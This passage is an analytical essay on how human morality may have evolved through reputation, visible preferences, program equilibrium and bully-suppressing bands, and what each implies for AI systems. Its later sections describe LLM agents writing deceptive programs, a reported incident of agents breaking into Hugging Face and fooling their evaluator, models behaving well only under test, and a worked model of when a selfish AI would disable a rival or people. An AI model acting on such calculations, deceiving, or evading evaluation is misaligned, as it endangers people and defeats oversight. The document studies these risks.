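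The first stage might work like this in the repeated game. Suppose a relationship actually has a δ of 0.9, but an impatient person acts as though it were 0.2, so he defects and loses the 16 points. If defecting made him feel as bad as losing 2 points, he would cooperate and keep the 16. Guilt would therefore benefit him even if nobody could see it. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes moral sentiments as settling the conflict between "short term expediency and long term prudence" in favour of prudence.

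On this account, a good reputation depends on resisting many small temptations, which is easier for someone who feels guilty about giving in. A long record of honesty is therefore some evidence of a conscience. This advantage in building a reputation could also have made people with a conscience more common than the 8 per cent needed in the example before anyone learned to recognise them.

Koliofotis treats this history as a hypothesis and doesn't test it. The history is also a problem for his defence of Frank, because if the feelings and their visible signs evolved at different stages, evolution may have been able to change one without the other.

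If Frank is right about the first stage, guilt began partly as a remedy for impatience. An AI system that already gave distant consequences their proper weight would not need that remedy, so a long record of honesty would be weaker evidence of a conscience in such a system than in a person.

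## What happens when minds are fully readable, or not readable at all?

Frank's theory of the emotions is about people who can read one another a little. AI systems may be able to read one another completely or not at all. Two programs could exchange source code and each work out exactly what the other will do, or two systems owned by rival companies could know only each other's past conduct. Economists have studied how selection shapes agents' preferences at both extremes.

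### Selecting for preferences

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered the indirect evolutionary approach. Agents in these models choose whatever best satisfies their own preferences, which may include a taste for fairness or revenge. The points they earn, not how satisfied they are, then determine how many descendants they have. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, used this approach to explain why people, like the farmer with the fierce temper, retaliate when the damage is already done.

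Suppose everyone in a population plays the prisoner's dilemma selfishly and gets 1 point per game. A few newcomers arrive who prefer to cooperate with anyone who shares this preference and to defect against everyone else. If preferences are visible, newcomers get 3 points when they play each other and 1 when they play anyone else. When they make up a share m of the population, they average 1 + 2m, so they do better than selfish players however rare they are. Newcomers who cooperated with everyone would fail even if their preferences were visible, because they would get 0 against each selfish player.

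Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised this in 2007. If agents can see one another's preferences, a stable population must reach an efficient outcome, which in this game means mutual cooperation. In a population that did worse, newcomers with the right preferences could recognise each other, cooperate and outcompete the rest.

If preferences are hidden, the newcomers can't tell whom to trust, and cooperating with everyone would earn them less than defecting. Ely and Yilankaya proved more generally in 2001 that when preferences are hidden, selection leads to a Nash equilibrium of the game scored in points, where no player could get more points by changing only their own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Unusual preferences can survive only if they lead to the same behaviour as selfishness.

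The 2007 paper also shows that, between these extremes, a signal that completely reveals a partner's preferences can upset an otherwise secure equilibrium, even if agents receive it very rarely. Newcomers can defect like everyone else and cooperate only when they are certain they have met another newcomer. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that a signal with almost no information doesn't have this effect, however often agents receive it. Fully inspecting a program once could therefore matter more than watching a face that reveals almost nothing for years.

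### When like meets like

Hidden preferences can still become moral if similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, found that selection then favours agents who partly want to do what would be best if everyone did the same. Such an agent tries to maximise

U(x, y) = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x),

where x is its own strategy, y is its partner's and π is the number of points it gets. The first term is its actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner copied it, and κ, the degree of morality, is how much this counts.

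The stable value of κ equals σ, the index of assortativity. For a rare type, σ is the chance that one of its members meets another member, minus the chance that a non-member meets one. If each child copies its preferences from one parent at random, a sibling of someone with a rare preference has a one-in-two chance of sharing it. People without the preference almost never have a sibling who has it, so σ between siblings is 1/2.

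We can apply this to the prisoner's dilemma by imagining a population of defectors with a rare type that cooperates on a small fraction x of occasions. This type loses x points per game against defectors and gains about 3x when it meets its own kind, so it spreads if 3σ > 1 − σ, or σ > 1/4. By Alger and Weibull's condition for games with two choices, cooperation then rises with σ as (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ).

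| Index of assortativity (σ) | How often agents cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | Never |
| 0.40 | 43% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.67 or more | Always |

An agent of this kind gives no weight to its partner's points. It values acting on a rule that would work if everyone followed it, so its morality is intrinsic but doesn't involve affection. If selection acted on AI systems that mostly dealt with copies of themselves, σ would be high and the same preference could spread even if the systems couldn't read each other's minds. A system would apply the preference equally to outsiders only if it couldn't tell them from copies.

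### Gauthier's argument and Binmore's reply

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two dispositions that a rational person might choose. Straightforward maximisers take whichever option is best for them at the time. Constrained maximisers cooperate with other constrained maximisers and defect against everyone else. If people can see these dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 points each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 because nobody cooperates with it. Gauthier concluded that a rational person would choose to be constrained.

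The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that this assumes people can bind themselves to a disposition before the game and reliably see whether their partners have done so, when they can do neither. Players who couldn't bind themselves would still be tempted to defect when the time came to move. If they had both abilities, they would be choosing commitments before moves, which is a different game from the prisoner's dilemma.

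Binmore's objection is persuasive for people, but computer programs can have both powers. A program can't change its strategy unless its code allows it, and another program can read that code in advance. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined the resulting game, in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could score more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stayed the same.

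### From exact copies to proofs

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Tennenholtz's example of a program called CliqueBot, which compares the other program's code with its own, character by character. CliqueBot cooperates if the code is identical and defects otherwise.

Two CliqueBots get 3 points each. If one player replaces its CliqueBot with anything else, the other CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once. Unlike in the ordinary game, where your partner's move doesn't depend on yours, changing your program here changes what your partner does. CliqueBot is fragile, though, because a renamed variable or an extra space makes it defect against a program that would have behaved the same way.

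Later researchers made a more tolerant program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It works in three steps:

1. It takes the other program's code and states a hypothesis: "This program will cooperate with me."
2. It searches for a formal proof of the hypothesis, checking every proof up to some maximum length.
3. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

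A DupocBot can easily find a proof that a program that always cooperates will cooperate with it. It can't find such a proof for a program that always defects, because its proof system can prove only true statements, so it never cooperates with a defector.

Two DupocBots cooperate when they meet, though the reason is harder to see. Each cooperates only if it proves that the other will, which seems circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that both proof searches succeed. If a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem implies that it can also prove the statement itself.

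If there were a short enough proof that two DupocBots both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can establish this from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate, so each program finds that proof and cooperates. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that this works with a limit on proof length, as long as the limit is large enough. The programs don't need identical code, because the proof is about what they do.

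A program can be too trusting even when it reads its partner's code. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. DupocBot reverses the rule and defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet. In the proof system they use, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the programs' searches either both succeed or both fail, and they make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates, which gives DupocBot 5 points and CupodBot 0.

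### Cooperating without caring

Neither CliqueBot nor DupocBot refers to payoffs or to its partner's welfare. Yet both can make believable commitments that, from a person, would need the backing of a conscience, a reputation or a court. If her mind were as readable as their code, the shopkeeper who gives correct change to keep her customers could promise never to cheat one who can't count, and anyone could check the promise by reading her mind.

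*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) raises a related problem for the models of visible preferences. These models usually assume that agents always play a Nash equilibrium according to their own preferences, so a selfish agent can't commit to cooperating with its own kind. Only an agent with different preferences gets the benefit of such a commitment. If selfish agents can also adopt conditional rules, caring about others needs some other advantage. Caring might be simpler than a separate rule for every kind of deal, as it may have been for human ancestors.

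This weakens the case that readable AI systems would have to care about each other, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't. DupocBot would also cooperate with a program that cooperates because it cares, if DupocBot could prove that the program will cooperate. Developers might prefer such a program because conditional code covers only the situations somebody foresaw, while an agent that wants its partner to do well has a reason to act decently in situations nobody foresaw.

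Readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation either, since two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. It can also support unfair deals. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that conditional programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Suppose one program cooperates and the other defects half the time, but each always defects if the other's code is changed. Their average payoffs are 1.5 and 4. A player who switched programs would get at most 1, so even the worse-off player has no reason to switch.

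### When nobody can see inside

Showing a partner more code helps only if the code reveals how the program will behave. Duclaux and colleagues say a player has "undetectable deviations" if it could always substitute a program that makes a different move but looks the same to its partner. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and neither chooses a program at random, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. A company could publish 99 per cent of a program and get no benefit if the other 1 per cent determined whether the program cooperated.

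If minds can't be read at all, a shopkeeper who cheats only when no one can see attracts as many customers as her honest neighbour, because their records look the same. She also makes a little extra from cheating. Selection would therefore tend to favour her, unless his sincerity had some other benefit, such as saving him from cheating when he wrongly thought no one was watching.

Cooperation itself can survive when minds are unreadable, because the repeated game requires only a record of past moves. If δ is above 0.5, a selfish player has reason to keep cooperating with a partner who would never forgive a defection. But the record must belong to a lasting identity, because an AI system that could cheat and return under a new name would have little to lose.

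For single deals, enforcement can replace the record. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points, so a fine deters it if the fine times the chance of being caught is more than 2. If an inspector catches one cheat in four, the fine has to be above 8 points. Enforcement works this way regardless of what the agents value, and it gives them no reason to value cooperation for its own sake.

### Language models reading programs

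Publishing a language model's code doesn't make the model readable in the way DupocBot is. The code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, and an honest model and a dishonest one could run the same code with different weights. Anyone can download the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but nobody can tell by reading them whether the model would break an agreement.

Researchers can identify some of what goes on inside a network, such as the feature behind much of GPT-4o's emergent misalignment. An agent that found this feature inactive in its partner would have some useful evidence, but DupocBot needs a proof that the partner will cooperate in this particular game. No current method can provide that proof for a large language model, since some other part of the network might cause it to defect.

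Language models can, however, write short programs to act for them, and other models can read these programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models understood 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma by asking them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and any revealing class names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better.

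Such a reader doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose two programs each cooperate if they judge the other to be of the same kind, and each judgement is right with probability q. Each program averages 1 + 3q − q² points, while a defector facing one of them averages 5 − 4q. At q = 0.88, the program averages about 2.87 points and the defector 1.48, and the program does better than the defector whenever q is above about 0.63. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using language models in a similar way, as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

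The calculation assumes that mistakes happen at random. The 239 programs came from a public library, and their authors weren't trying to fool a language model. Someone who wanted to cheat would look for code that the model misunderstands and use it every time.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, but had different instructions. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so without deception or exploitation, and some could deceive wherever it helped. The agents wrote a new program for each of ten matches, after seeing their opponent's previous one.

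One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player got 1 point for a coin of its own colour and lost 2 when the opponent took one, so players could cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

Only the agents allowed to deceive often wrote programs mainly to mislead their opponents, so visible code didn't prevent deception. But they didn't score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost some points to the other two types, though the exploitation was moderate.

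The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat, relying mostly on past moves even though they could read their opponents' code.

The researchers then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Readable code allowed cooperation but didn't guarantee it. The agents' goals came from their instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether competition would give a model cooperative values.

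### Knowing which model is on the other side

An AI agent could try to imitate CliqueBot by checking whether its partner runs on a model it already knows. A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short string that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. An agent with a copy of its partner's weights could compare their hash with a published one. If the weights are secret and run on another company's computers, the agent would have to trust either that company or the maker of special hardware that signs a statement about which weights produced a reply.

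Even identical weights wouldn't guarantee that two agents behave alike. Every agent in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment had the same weights, but some wrote deceptive programs because their instructions allowed it. An agent that checked only the weights would have mistaken those agents for its own kind. To predict a partner's choice, it would also need to know the partner's instructions and anything else the partner had read or remembered that might affect that choice.

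Shared weights might still help agents predict each other. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports of the 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents worked together to trick the system evaluating them, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. If they all had the same goal, they weren't in a prisoner's dilemma and didn't need to trust one another. If each wanted only its own success, the sacrifices are harder to explain, though agents running on the same model may have expected the others to reason as they did.

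An agent with its partner's weights and instructions could also run the partner thousands of times in simulated deals before making a real one. No human ancestor could do this to a neighbour. But as Duclaux and colleagues point out, a system can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere, so testing deters cheating only if the system can't distinguish tests from real deals. In the earlier example, a model with an unrelated goal still cooperated whenever it thought the chance of a test was above about 9 per cent. Making one deal in ten a realistic test could therefore keep such a model cooperating, though its partners still wouldn't know why it cooperated.

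## What did rough equality of power contribute to human morality?

Fines deter cheating only if somebody can impose them, even on the strongest member of a group. Mobile bands of hunter-gatherers have no police or courts to do this. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that they can manage without them because no member is strong enough to defeat several others. He thought living this way for thousands of generations helped give people a conscience.

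### How bands control bullies

Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas live in hierarchies, and so do most people today. Nomadic foragers usually don't, at least among the men. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, argued that foragers deliberately keep one another equal, whereas earlier researchers had mostly attributed the equality to foragers' circumstances. He called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy because the followers dominate anyone who tries to boss them around.

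In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm illustrates the milder methods with the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen Inuit hunters with whom the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived in the 1960s. A forceful man named Inuttiaq led the band's church services and began telling people when to stand. They obeyed at first, but gradually most of them began to ignore him, and he gave up. The Utku also disapproved of any display of anger, and after Briggs failed to hide hers, they kept her at the edge of camp life for three months.

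*Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination as ways foragers can resist a bully. In a desertion, everyone else moves away and leaves the bully behind.

For his 2012 book *Moral Origins*, Boehm surveyed records of 50 foraging societies to see how often groups had killed one of their own members for bad behaviour. He chose societies of the kind he thought most common in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. *The moral consequences of social selection* (Boehm, 2014) reports that such killings appeared in the records of 24 societies, for the following reasons.

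| Reason for the killing | Reports |
|---|---|
| Intimidating the group | 21 |
| Sexual offences, such as incest | 6 |
| Endangering the group by breaking a taboo | 5 |
| Theft or cheating | 2 |
| Betrayal or another serious offence | 4 |
| Not given | 7 |

Intimidation is the reason in 21 of the 38 reports that give one. The records are incomplete and cover only about a century, so Boehm predicts that 10,000 years of complete records would show that every such society had killed a bully. But 11 of the 21 reports are about malicious sorcery. A band may really fear a sorcerer, but someone accused of sorcery may never have bullied anyone. Of the other ten, five are about repeated murder, two about psychotic aggression and only three about other kinds of tyranny.

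Dishonesty seems to have worried bands less. Boehm looked more closely at ten of the societies and found that all of them punished theft, but only about half punished lying or cheating. People mostly dealt with cheats by avoiding them. Group punishment is therefore a better explanation for why foragers don't bully one another than for why they are honest.

### Why would anyone help the victim?

A bystander who confronts a bully may get hurt, and could leave the job to someone else. *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (Gavrilets, 2012) uses a mathematical model to test whether a tendency to help could evolve anyway. In the model, group members differ in fighting ability, and stronger ones take resources from weaker ones and so have more offspring. Genes influence whether a bystander steps in. According to NIMBioS, a mathematical biology institute, the model shows that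 helping victims can evolve because it is beneficial in the long term despite the risk, and that this help keeps resources equal.

A much simpler example than Gavrilets's shows how a bystander could benefit from preventing a theft. Suppose three men have 10 units of food each, and each man's chance of fathering the band's next child is proportional to the square of his food. If they all keep their food, each has a one-in-three chance. If the strongest man takes the weakest man's food, he has 20 units, and the bystander's chance falls to 100/(400 + 100), or 20 per cent, even though he lost no food.

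Now suppose the bystander loses 1 unit by stepping in. If he saves the victim's food, his chance is 81/(81 + 200), or about 29 per cent. If he fails, his chance is 81/(81 + 400), or about 17 per cent. Stepping in is therefore worthwhile if it works more than about 26 per cent of the time. Weapons or allies make success more likely.

The result depends heavily on squaring each man's food. If each man's chance were proportional to his food, the theft would leave the bystander's chance at one in three, and he would only lose by interfering. So this kind of helping requires that a bully can turn a gain in food into a much larger gain in offspring.

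Gavrilets, quoted in Science on Religion's *The evolution of egalitarianism* (2013), suggests that purely selfish tendencies could have led to empathy and moral values this way. This goes further than explaining why people intervene, because a gene could make a bystander step in either by making him sympathise with the victim or by making him resent the bully.

Bands can also make punishment less risky than a fight. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, writes that foragers often agree beforehand to kill someone and choose one person, typically a relative of the target, to ambush him. Economic models often treat punishment as a sacrifice for the group, which makes it puzzling that anyone volunteers. Boehm (2012), in *Costs and benefits in hunter-gatherer punishment*, replies that punishers don't necessarily make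 the sacrifice these models assume. He adds that people who take no part often have reasons related to how their society is organised, and aren't just leaving the work to others.

### From punishment to conscience

A man whose band kills him can't have more children or support the ones he has. Suppose that bullies would have 20 per cent more children than other men if nobody stopped them, and that being killed by the band halves the number a bully has. If bands kill a share p of bullies, bullies have on average 1.2(1 − p/2) times as many children as other men, so they have fewer than other men when p is above one third.

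When p is 35 per cent, bullies have 1 per cent fewer children than other men. If children simply inherited the tendency to bully, this disadvantage would reduce bullies from half of the population to 1 per cent in about 460 generations, or 11,500 years at 25 years per generation. Real inheritance is more complicated, but executions could have a large effect over time even if they made little difference in each generation. Shaming and ostracism reduce a person's chances of having children by less, but they happen much more often.

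People who could control themselves avoided these losses. Boehm argues that selection therefore favoured a conscience, which makes people feel emotions such as shame before they do something that would provoke the group. Feeling ashamed at the thought of taking someone's meat is much less harmful to a person than taking it and losing their friends.

Boehm uses the biologist Richard Alexander's definition of conscience, which is less flattering than the everyday one. Conscience in this sense helps people stay out of trouble, but it also leads them to cheat a little when they are likely to benefit. It would make the shopkeeper who fears losing her customers more careful, but it would not make her like her neighbour, who doesn't want to cheat anyone.

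### Did executions make people less aggressive?

The primatologist Wrangham thinks that executions also changed people's temperament. His version of Boehm's theory, the execution hypothesis, concerns reactive aggression, which is the hot-tempered response to provocation or threat. Executioners plan their violence, so executions could have made people calmer without making them less capable of planned killing. The farmer in the earlier example, whose fierce temper protected his sheep, would have risked execution if he had often turned that temper on his own band.

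Chimpanzees also attack members of their own group in gangs, so Wrangham has to explain why they haven't become as peaceful as humans. He reviewed 13 cases Boehm had collected. The top-ranking male was an attacker in six and a victim in only three, and whoever held the top rank afterwards had always led the attack. The ability to form coalitions is therefore not enough to produce equality, because subordinates can also side with a bully. Wrangham argues that humans did better because language let them agree on a target in advance and plan a safe way to kill him.

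Boehm gave more credit to weapons, which make differences in strength less important. Wrangham objects that the timing is wrong. People already had sophisticated spears 400,000 years ago, but signs that humans were becoming tamer date from about 300,000 years ago, and bows came much later. Wrangham acknowledges a similar gap in his own explanation, since nobody has explained why our ancestors would have developed better language than Neanderthals before they became less aggressive.

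The signs of tameness in humans include shorter faces, smaller teeth and smaller differences between men and women. Domesticated animals often show the same changes, and genetic comparisons with Neanderthals also fit the idea that humans became tamer. But the history of Belyaev's foxes makes it less certain that tameness brings such changes. Fossils provide little direct evidence about fighting. One comparison that Wrangham cites found skull injuries in about 5 per cent of both early modern humans and Neanderthals, although hunting accidents could have caused many of them.

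Other processes could also have made people less aggressive. Women might have preferred gentler men, or larger brains might have given people more self-control. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* (Del Savio and Mameli, 2020) discusses the role of people's own choices in this process. Wrangham reports Del Savio and Mameli's suggestion that groups could exclude bullies from resources without killing them. He answers that any alternative has to explain why the strongest man couldn't take what he wanted. He doubts that ostracism would have worked without the threat of something worse, but nobody has shown whether it would have.

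The execution hypothesis also lacks a formal model of when subordinates benefit from killing the strongest male, who might be useful to them in conflicts with other groups. Gavrilets's model doesn't settle this, because its helpers join ongoing fights rather than plan killings.

### Were early humans really equal?

All this assumes that human ancestors lived in roughly equal bands for a very long time. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, think many researchers have accepted this too quickly. They reviewed evidence from 34 regions of the world and found that people without agriculture often live in larger, more settled and more unequal societies than many researchers assume. They concluded from archaeological findings at 27 African sites of the Middle Stone Age that such societies probably existed throughout the Late Pleistocene, which began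 about 130,000 years ago, if not earlier.

Boehm's survey isn't evidence against this objection, because he included only the kind of society he believed had been typical. The survey describes what happens in those societies but doesn't measure how common they were.

Wengrow and Graeber, in *Farewell to the childhood of man*, suggest that people may have switched between hierarchy and equality. They point to grand burials and monuments from 40,000 to 10,000 years ago, and argue that foragers in highly seasonal environments deliberately changed how they organised themselves. If bullies did badly for half the year and well for the other half, selection against them would have been weaker than Boehm's account requires. Selection might even have favoured people who could tell which behaviour suited the season.

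Equal shares are also poor evidence that people were enforcing equality. In Boehm's account of early scavenging, a group that drove big cats away from a dead elephant had enough meat for everyone to eat well, even if nobody stopped the strongest males from eating first. An antelope is much smaller, so a dominant male could keep most of it unless others stopped him. Boehm thinks control of bullies became more important about 250,000 years ago, when people began to hunt such animals regularly. But bones that show people shared meat don't show what would have happened to someone who refused.

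Members of a band may also differ in influence and still ignore every order a skilled hunter gives, as the Utku did. To find out whether foragers enforce equality, researchers have to watch how the foragers respond when someone tries to take control.

Showing that this behaviour changed human genes is harder still. In the example above, the result depended on p, the share of bullies whom bands killed. Wrangham says nobody can work out how often such killings happened in the Pleistocene. Boehm's survey counts societies with a record of killing, so it doesn't measure p. Parents can also teach restraint, so people may control their tempers because they grew up among others who did. Boehm wrote that he had "no smoking gun" for the evolution of genetic altruism, though he was more confident about the political part of his theory.

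### Restraint and concern for others

Even if Boehm is right about the past, people who restrain themselves may still want to dominate others. *Creating a Compassionate World* quotes him as saying that humans can stay equal only by consciously suppressing their innate tendencies toward dominance. History supports him, because some people again ruled over others when chiefdoms began to spread about 5,000 years ago, and some of the states that followed were extremely despotic. Enforcement may have changed human nature, but it left many people willing to take power when they could.

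A coalition can also enforce rules that have nothing to do with kindness. In Boehm's survey, bands killed people for breaking taboos and for alleged sorcery. Wrangham thinks once the men of a group could kill a bully together, they could force everyone else to conform. This would help explain why people follow norms and worry about what others think, but the norms might be cruel. Equality among men also often didn't extend fully to women.

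Partner choice better explains concern for others. Boehm notes that people prefer generous partners for marriage and foraging. Among the Aché, a South American people, those who had been generous received more help when they were sick or injured than those who had been well off but stingy. Generous people may therefore have had more children and tended to pair up with each other. But a stingy person who knew this would have reason to give away meat too, so we still need something like Frank's theory to explain why sincere generosity did better than calculated generosity.

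Concern for others may also be older than enforcement. Wrangham separates sympathy from feelings about fairness, such as guilt and obligation. Other animals show signs of compassion, but only humans seem to have feelings about fairness. If sympathy began with parental care, as van Schaik and colleagues argue, executions weren't needed to create it, but they may have made it safer to extend sympathy to people outside the family.

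The prisoner's dilemma shows how this could work. If a band takes 3 points from every defector, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 instead of 5, while two cooperators still get 3 each. In a band of cooperators, a person who cares about everyone is then no longer at a disadvantage to one who exploits them. But she does no better than a selfish person who cooperates to avoid the penalty, since both earn 3. Something besides enforcement has to give caring an advantage over selfish calculation. Caring might be simpler, for example, or it might prevent mistakes about who is watching.

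### Which features would AI systems need to share?

Enforcement among equals depended on several features of band life, and people could build some of them into a society of AI systems.

| Feature | In a foraging band | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| No member is safe from a coalition | Several people can ambush even the strongest man | Others must be able to stop a system and all its copies |
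| Leaving is costly | Someone who lives alone has nobody to share food with or to help in an illness | A system might move to other computers or find new customers |
| Members meet again | People live and hunt together for years | A system might return under a new name |
| Others can see what members do | People share a camp and gossip | Activity logs could show more than gossip, if someone reads them |

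The first feature matters most, because without it the other members of a group can't punish the one they have most reason to fear. Punishing that member also requires coordination, as the chimpanzee attacks show. AI agents might coordinate easily, because they can exchange messages far faster than any band could gossip. But they could also use this ability to combine against people or to protect a dominant system.

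Punishment also has to affect later generations to change what agents want. In Boehm's theory it does, because people who provoke their band leave fewer children. Fining a company whose AI agent cheats doesn't change the agent's weights. The fine might lead the company to retrain or replace the model, and the next version would then cheat less where anyone could catch it. Whether that version also cared about the people it dealt with would depend on how the company trained it.

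## What if AI systems are unequal, or one has no rivals?

A foraging band can restrain its strongest member because a few others acting together can kill him. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that, among people in general, the weakest can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

A century later, David Hume considered what would happen without this rough equality. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. Hume thought the "laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would owe them no justice. Zagorac's *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* calls the passage controversial. *Hume on Resentment* explains that the creatures could obey orders, give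 up their possessions and resent their position, but would have no part in the conventions that create duties of justice.

Justice in this sense is like the honesty of the shopkeeper who fears losing her customers, while humanity is more like her neighbour's honesty, which doesn't depend on what customers can do to him. Hume wrote that Europeans who imagined themselves this far above Native Americans had abandoned humanity as well as justice in dealing with them, so he didn't assume that humanity would always be enough.

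### An agent that nobody can restrain

The most extreme inequality would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and would control major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent AI system that nobody could threaten or obstruct.

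Selfish reasons for cooperating, such as avoiding fines, protecting a reputation or being chosen as a partner, mostly depend on what others can do in response. A bad reputation hurts an agent only if it needs something from the people who hear about it. Customers can punish a dishonest shopkeeper by going elsewhere because there is another shop and she needs their money. An AI that had no rivals and could take whatever it wanted would lose nothing if people distrusted it, and they would have nowhere else to go.

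Bostrom makes a similar point about governments. Today, a badly run country may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration or learn from a more successful neighbour. None of this could correct a bad singleton, because it would have no competitors or neighbours.

### When an agent can disable its partner

An agent may also have some chance of permanently disabling a rival. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how high this chance can be before a selfish agent stops cooperating.

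The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the discount factor, δ, is 0.9. Suppose a player who defects also has a probability w of permanently disabling its partner. If the defector succeeds, it earns 4 points in every later round. If it fails, the partner never cooperates again, so both players get 1 point per round.

Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Defecting earns 5 points at once. The later rounds are worth another 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 36 points if the partner is out of action, and 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9 points if it is not. Cooperation therefore pays only when

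30 > 5 + 36w + 9(1 − w).

This simplifies to 27w < 16, so w must be below about 0.59. A selfish player with a 50 per cent chance of disabling its partner would still cooperate, but one with a 70 per cent chance would attack.

The calculation assumes that the player knows w, cares only about its own points and has one chance to attack. It also assumes that the partner can't attack first and can respond to a failed attack only by refusing to cooperate. The threshold changes substantially under other assumptions.

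| Change to the game | Cooperation pays while w is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| The player values future points almost as much as present ones | 0.67 |
| After a failed attack, the partner disables the attacker, who then gets 0 | 0.69 |
| Disabling the partner brings only 3 points per round | 0.89 |
| The player can try again every round | 0.13 |

In the ordinary repeated game, enough patience makes cooperation worthwhile. Here, even a perfectly patient player attacks if w is above two thirds, because patience also makes it care more about the later gains from an attack. The partner is safest when it does something valuable that the attacker couldn't do alone. If disabling the partner gave the attacker less than about 2.8 points per round, an attack wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were certain.

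The game also shows why a long record of cooperation may be weak evidence of what a system will do once it becomes more powerful. If w slowly rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a selfish player may cooperate for years and then attack. But a player that cares about its partner enough to value each of the partner's points at more than about 0.37 of its own keeps cooperating even when w is 1, since 30 + 30 × 0.37 is slightly more than the 41 points it would get by attacking.

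### Lasting rivalry among AI systems

In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems remain strong enough that none can overrule or safely attack the others. Cooperation could then keep benefiting them for as long as the balance lasted, but it wouldn't be guaranteed, because rivals can also get stuck in mutual defection. Bostrom gives arms races as an example of a problem that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

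Rivalry gives better grounds for expecting AI systems to cooperate than for expecting them to value cooperation. Two selfish players also cooperate when w is low, so rivalry, like enforcement in a band, doesn't by itself favour sincere concern over calculation.

### AI systems that are equal to one another but far above people

AI systems might be evenly matched with one another while people become as weak as Hume's creatures. This could happen without an attack, if people gradually let AI systems make the important decisions. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi expects very strong pressure to hand over decisions in this way once superintelligent systems exist.

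The systems might then keep their agreements with one another, and even care about fairness among themselves, without treating people the same way. Human values also formed among rough equals, and people are inconsistent toward creatures that can't retaliate. For example, many people who love animals also eat them. If AI systems learned to cooperate only by dealing with one another, any concern for people would have to come from somewhere else, such as human text or training done while developers could still change the systems.

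AI systems might still benefit from treating people well in some circumstances. Suppose two rival AI systems each control 49 per cent of the world's military power and people control 2 per cent. Either system could gain a majority by allying with people, so both would have a reason to offer them good terms. But the two systems could also ally with each other and divide everything people owned. If one system grew to 51 per cent, it wouldn't need an ally.

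People might also be safer if AI systems relied on the same property laws that protected people. Breaking those laws to take human property could make the systems doubt that their own property was safe. This protection would be weak if the systems could easily agree on a rule that covered only AI systems.

### An AI system with no rivals

An AI system with no rivals couldn't acquire cooperative values by competing with equals. Those values would have to come from its training or from an earlier period when it had rivals. Without such values, it would have little reason to cooperate with anyone who couldn't be useful to it.

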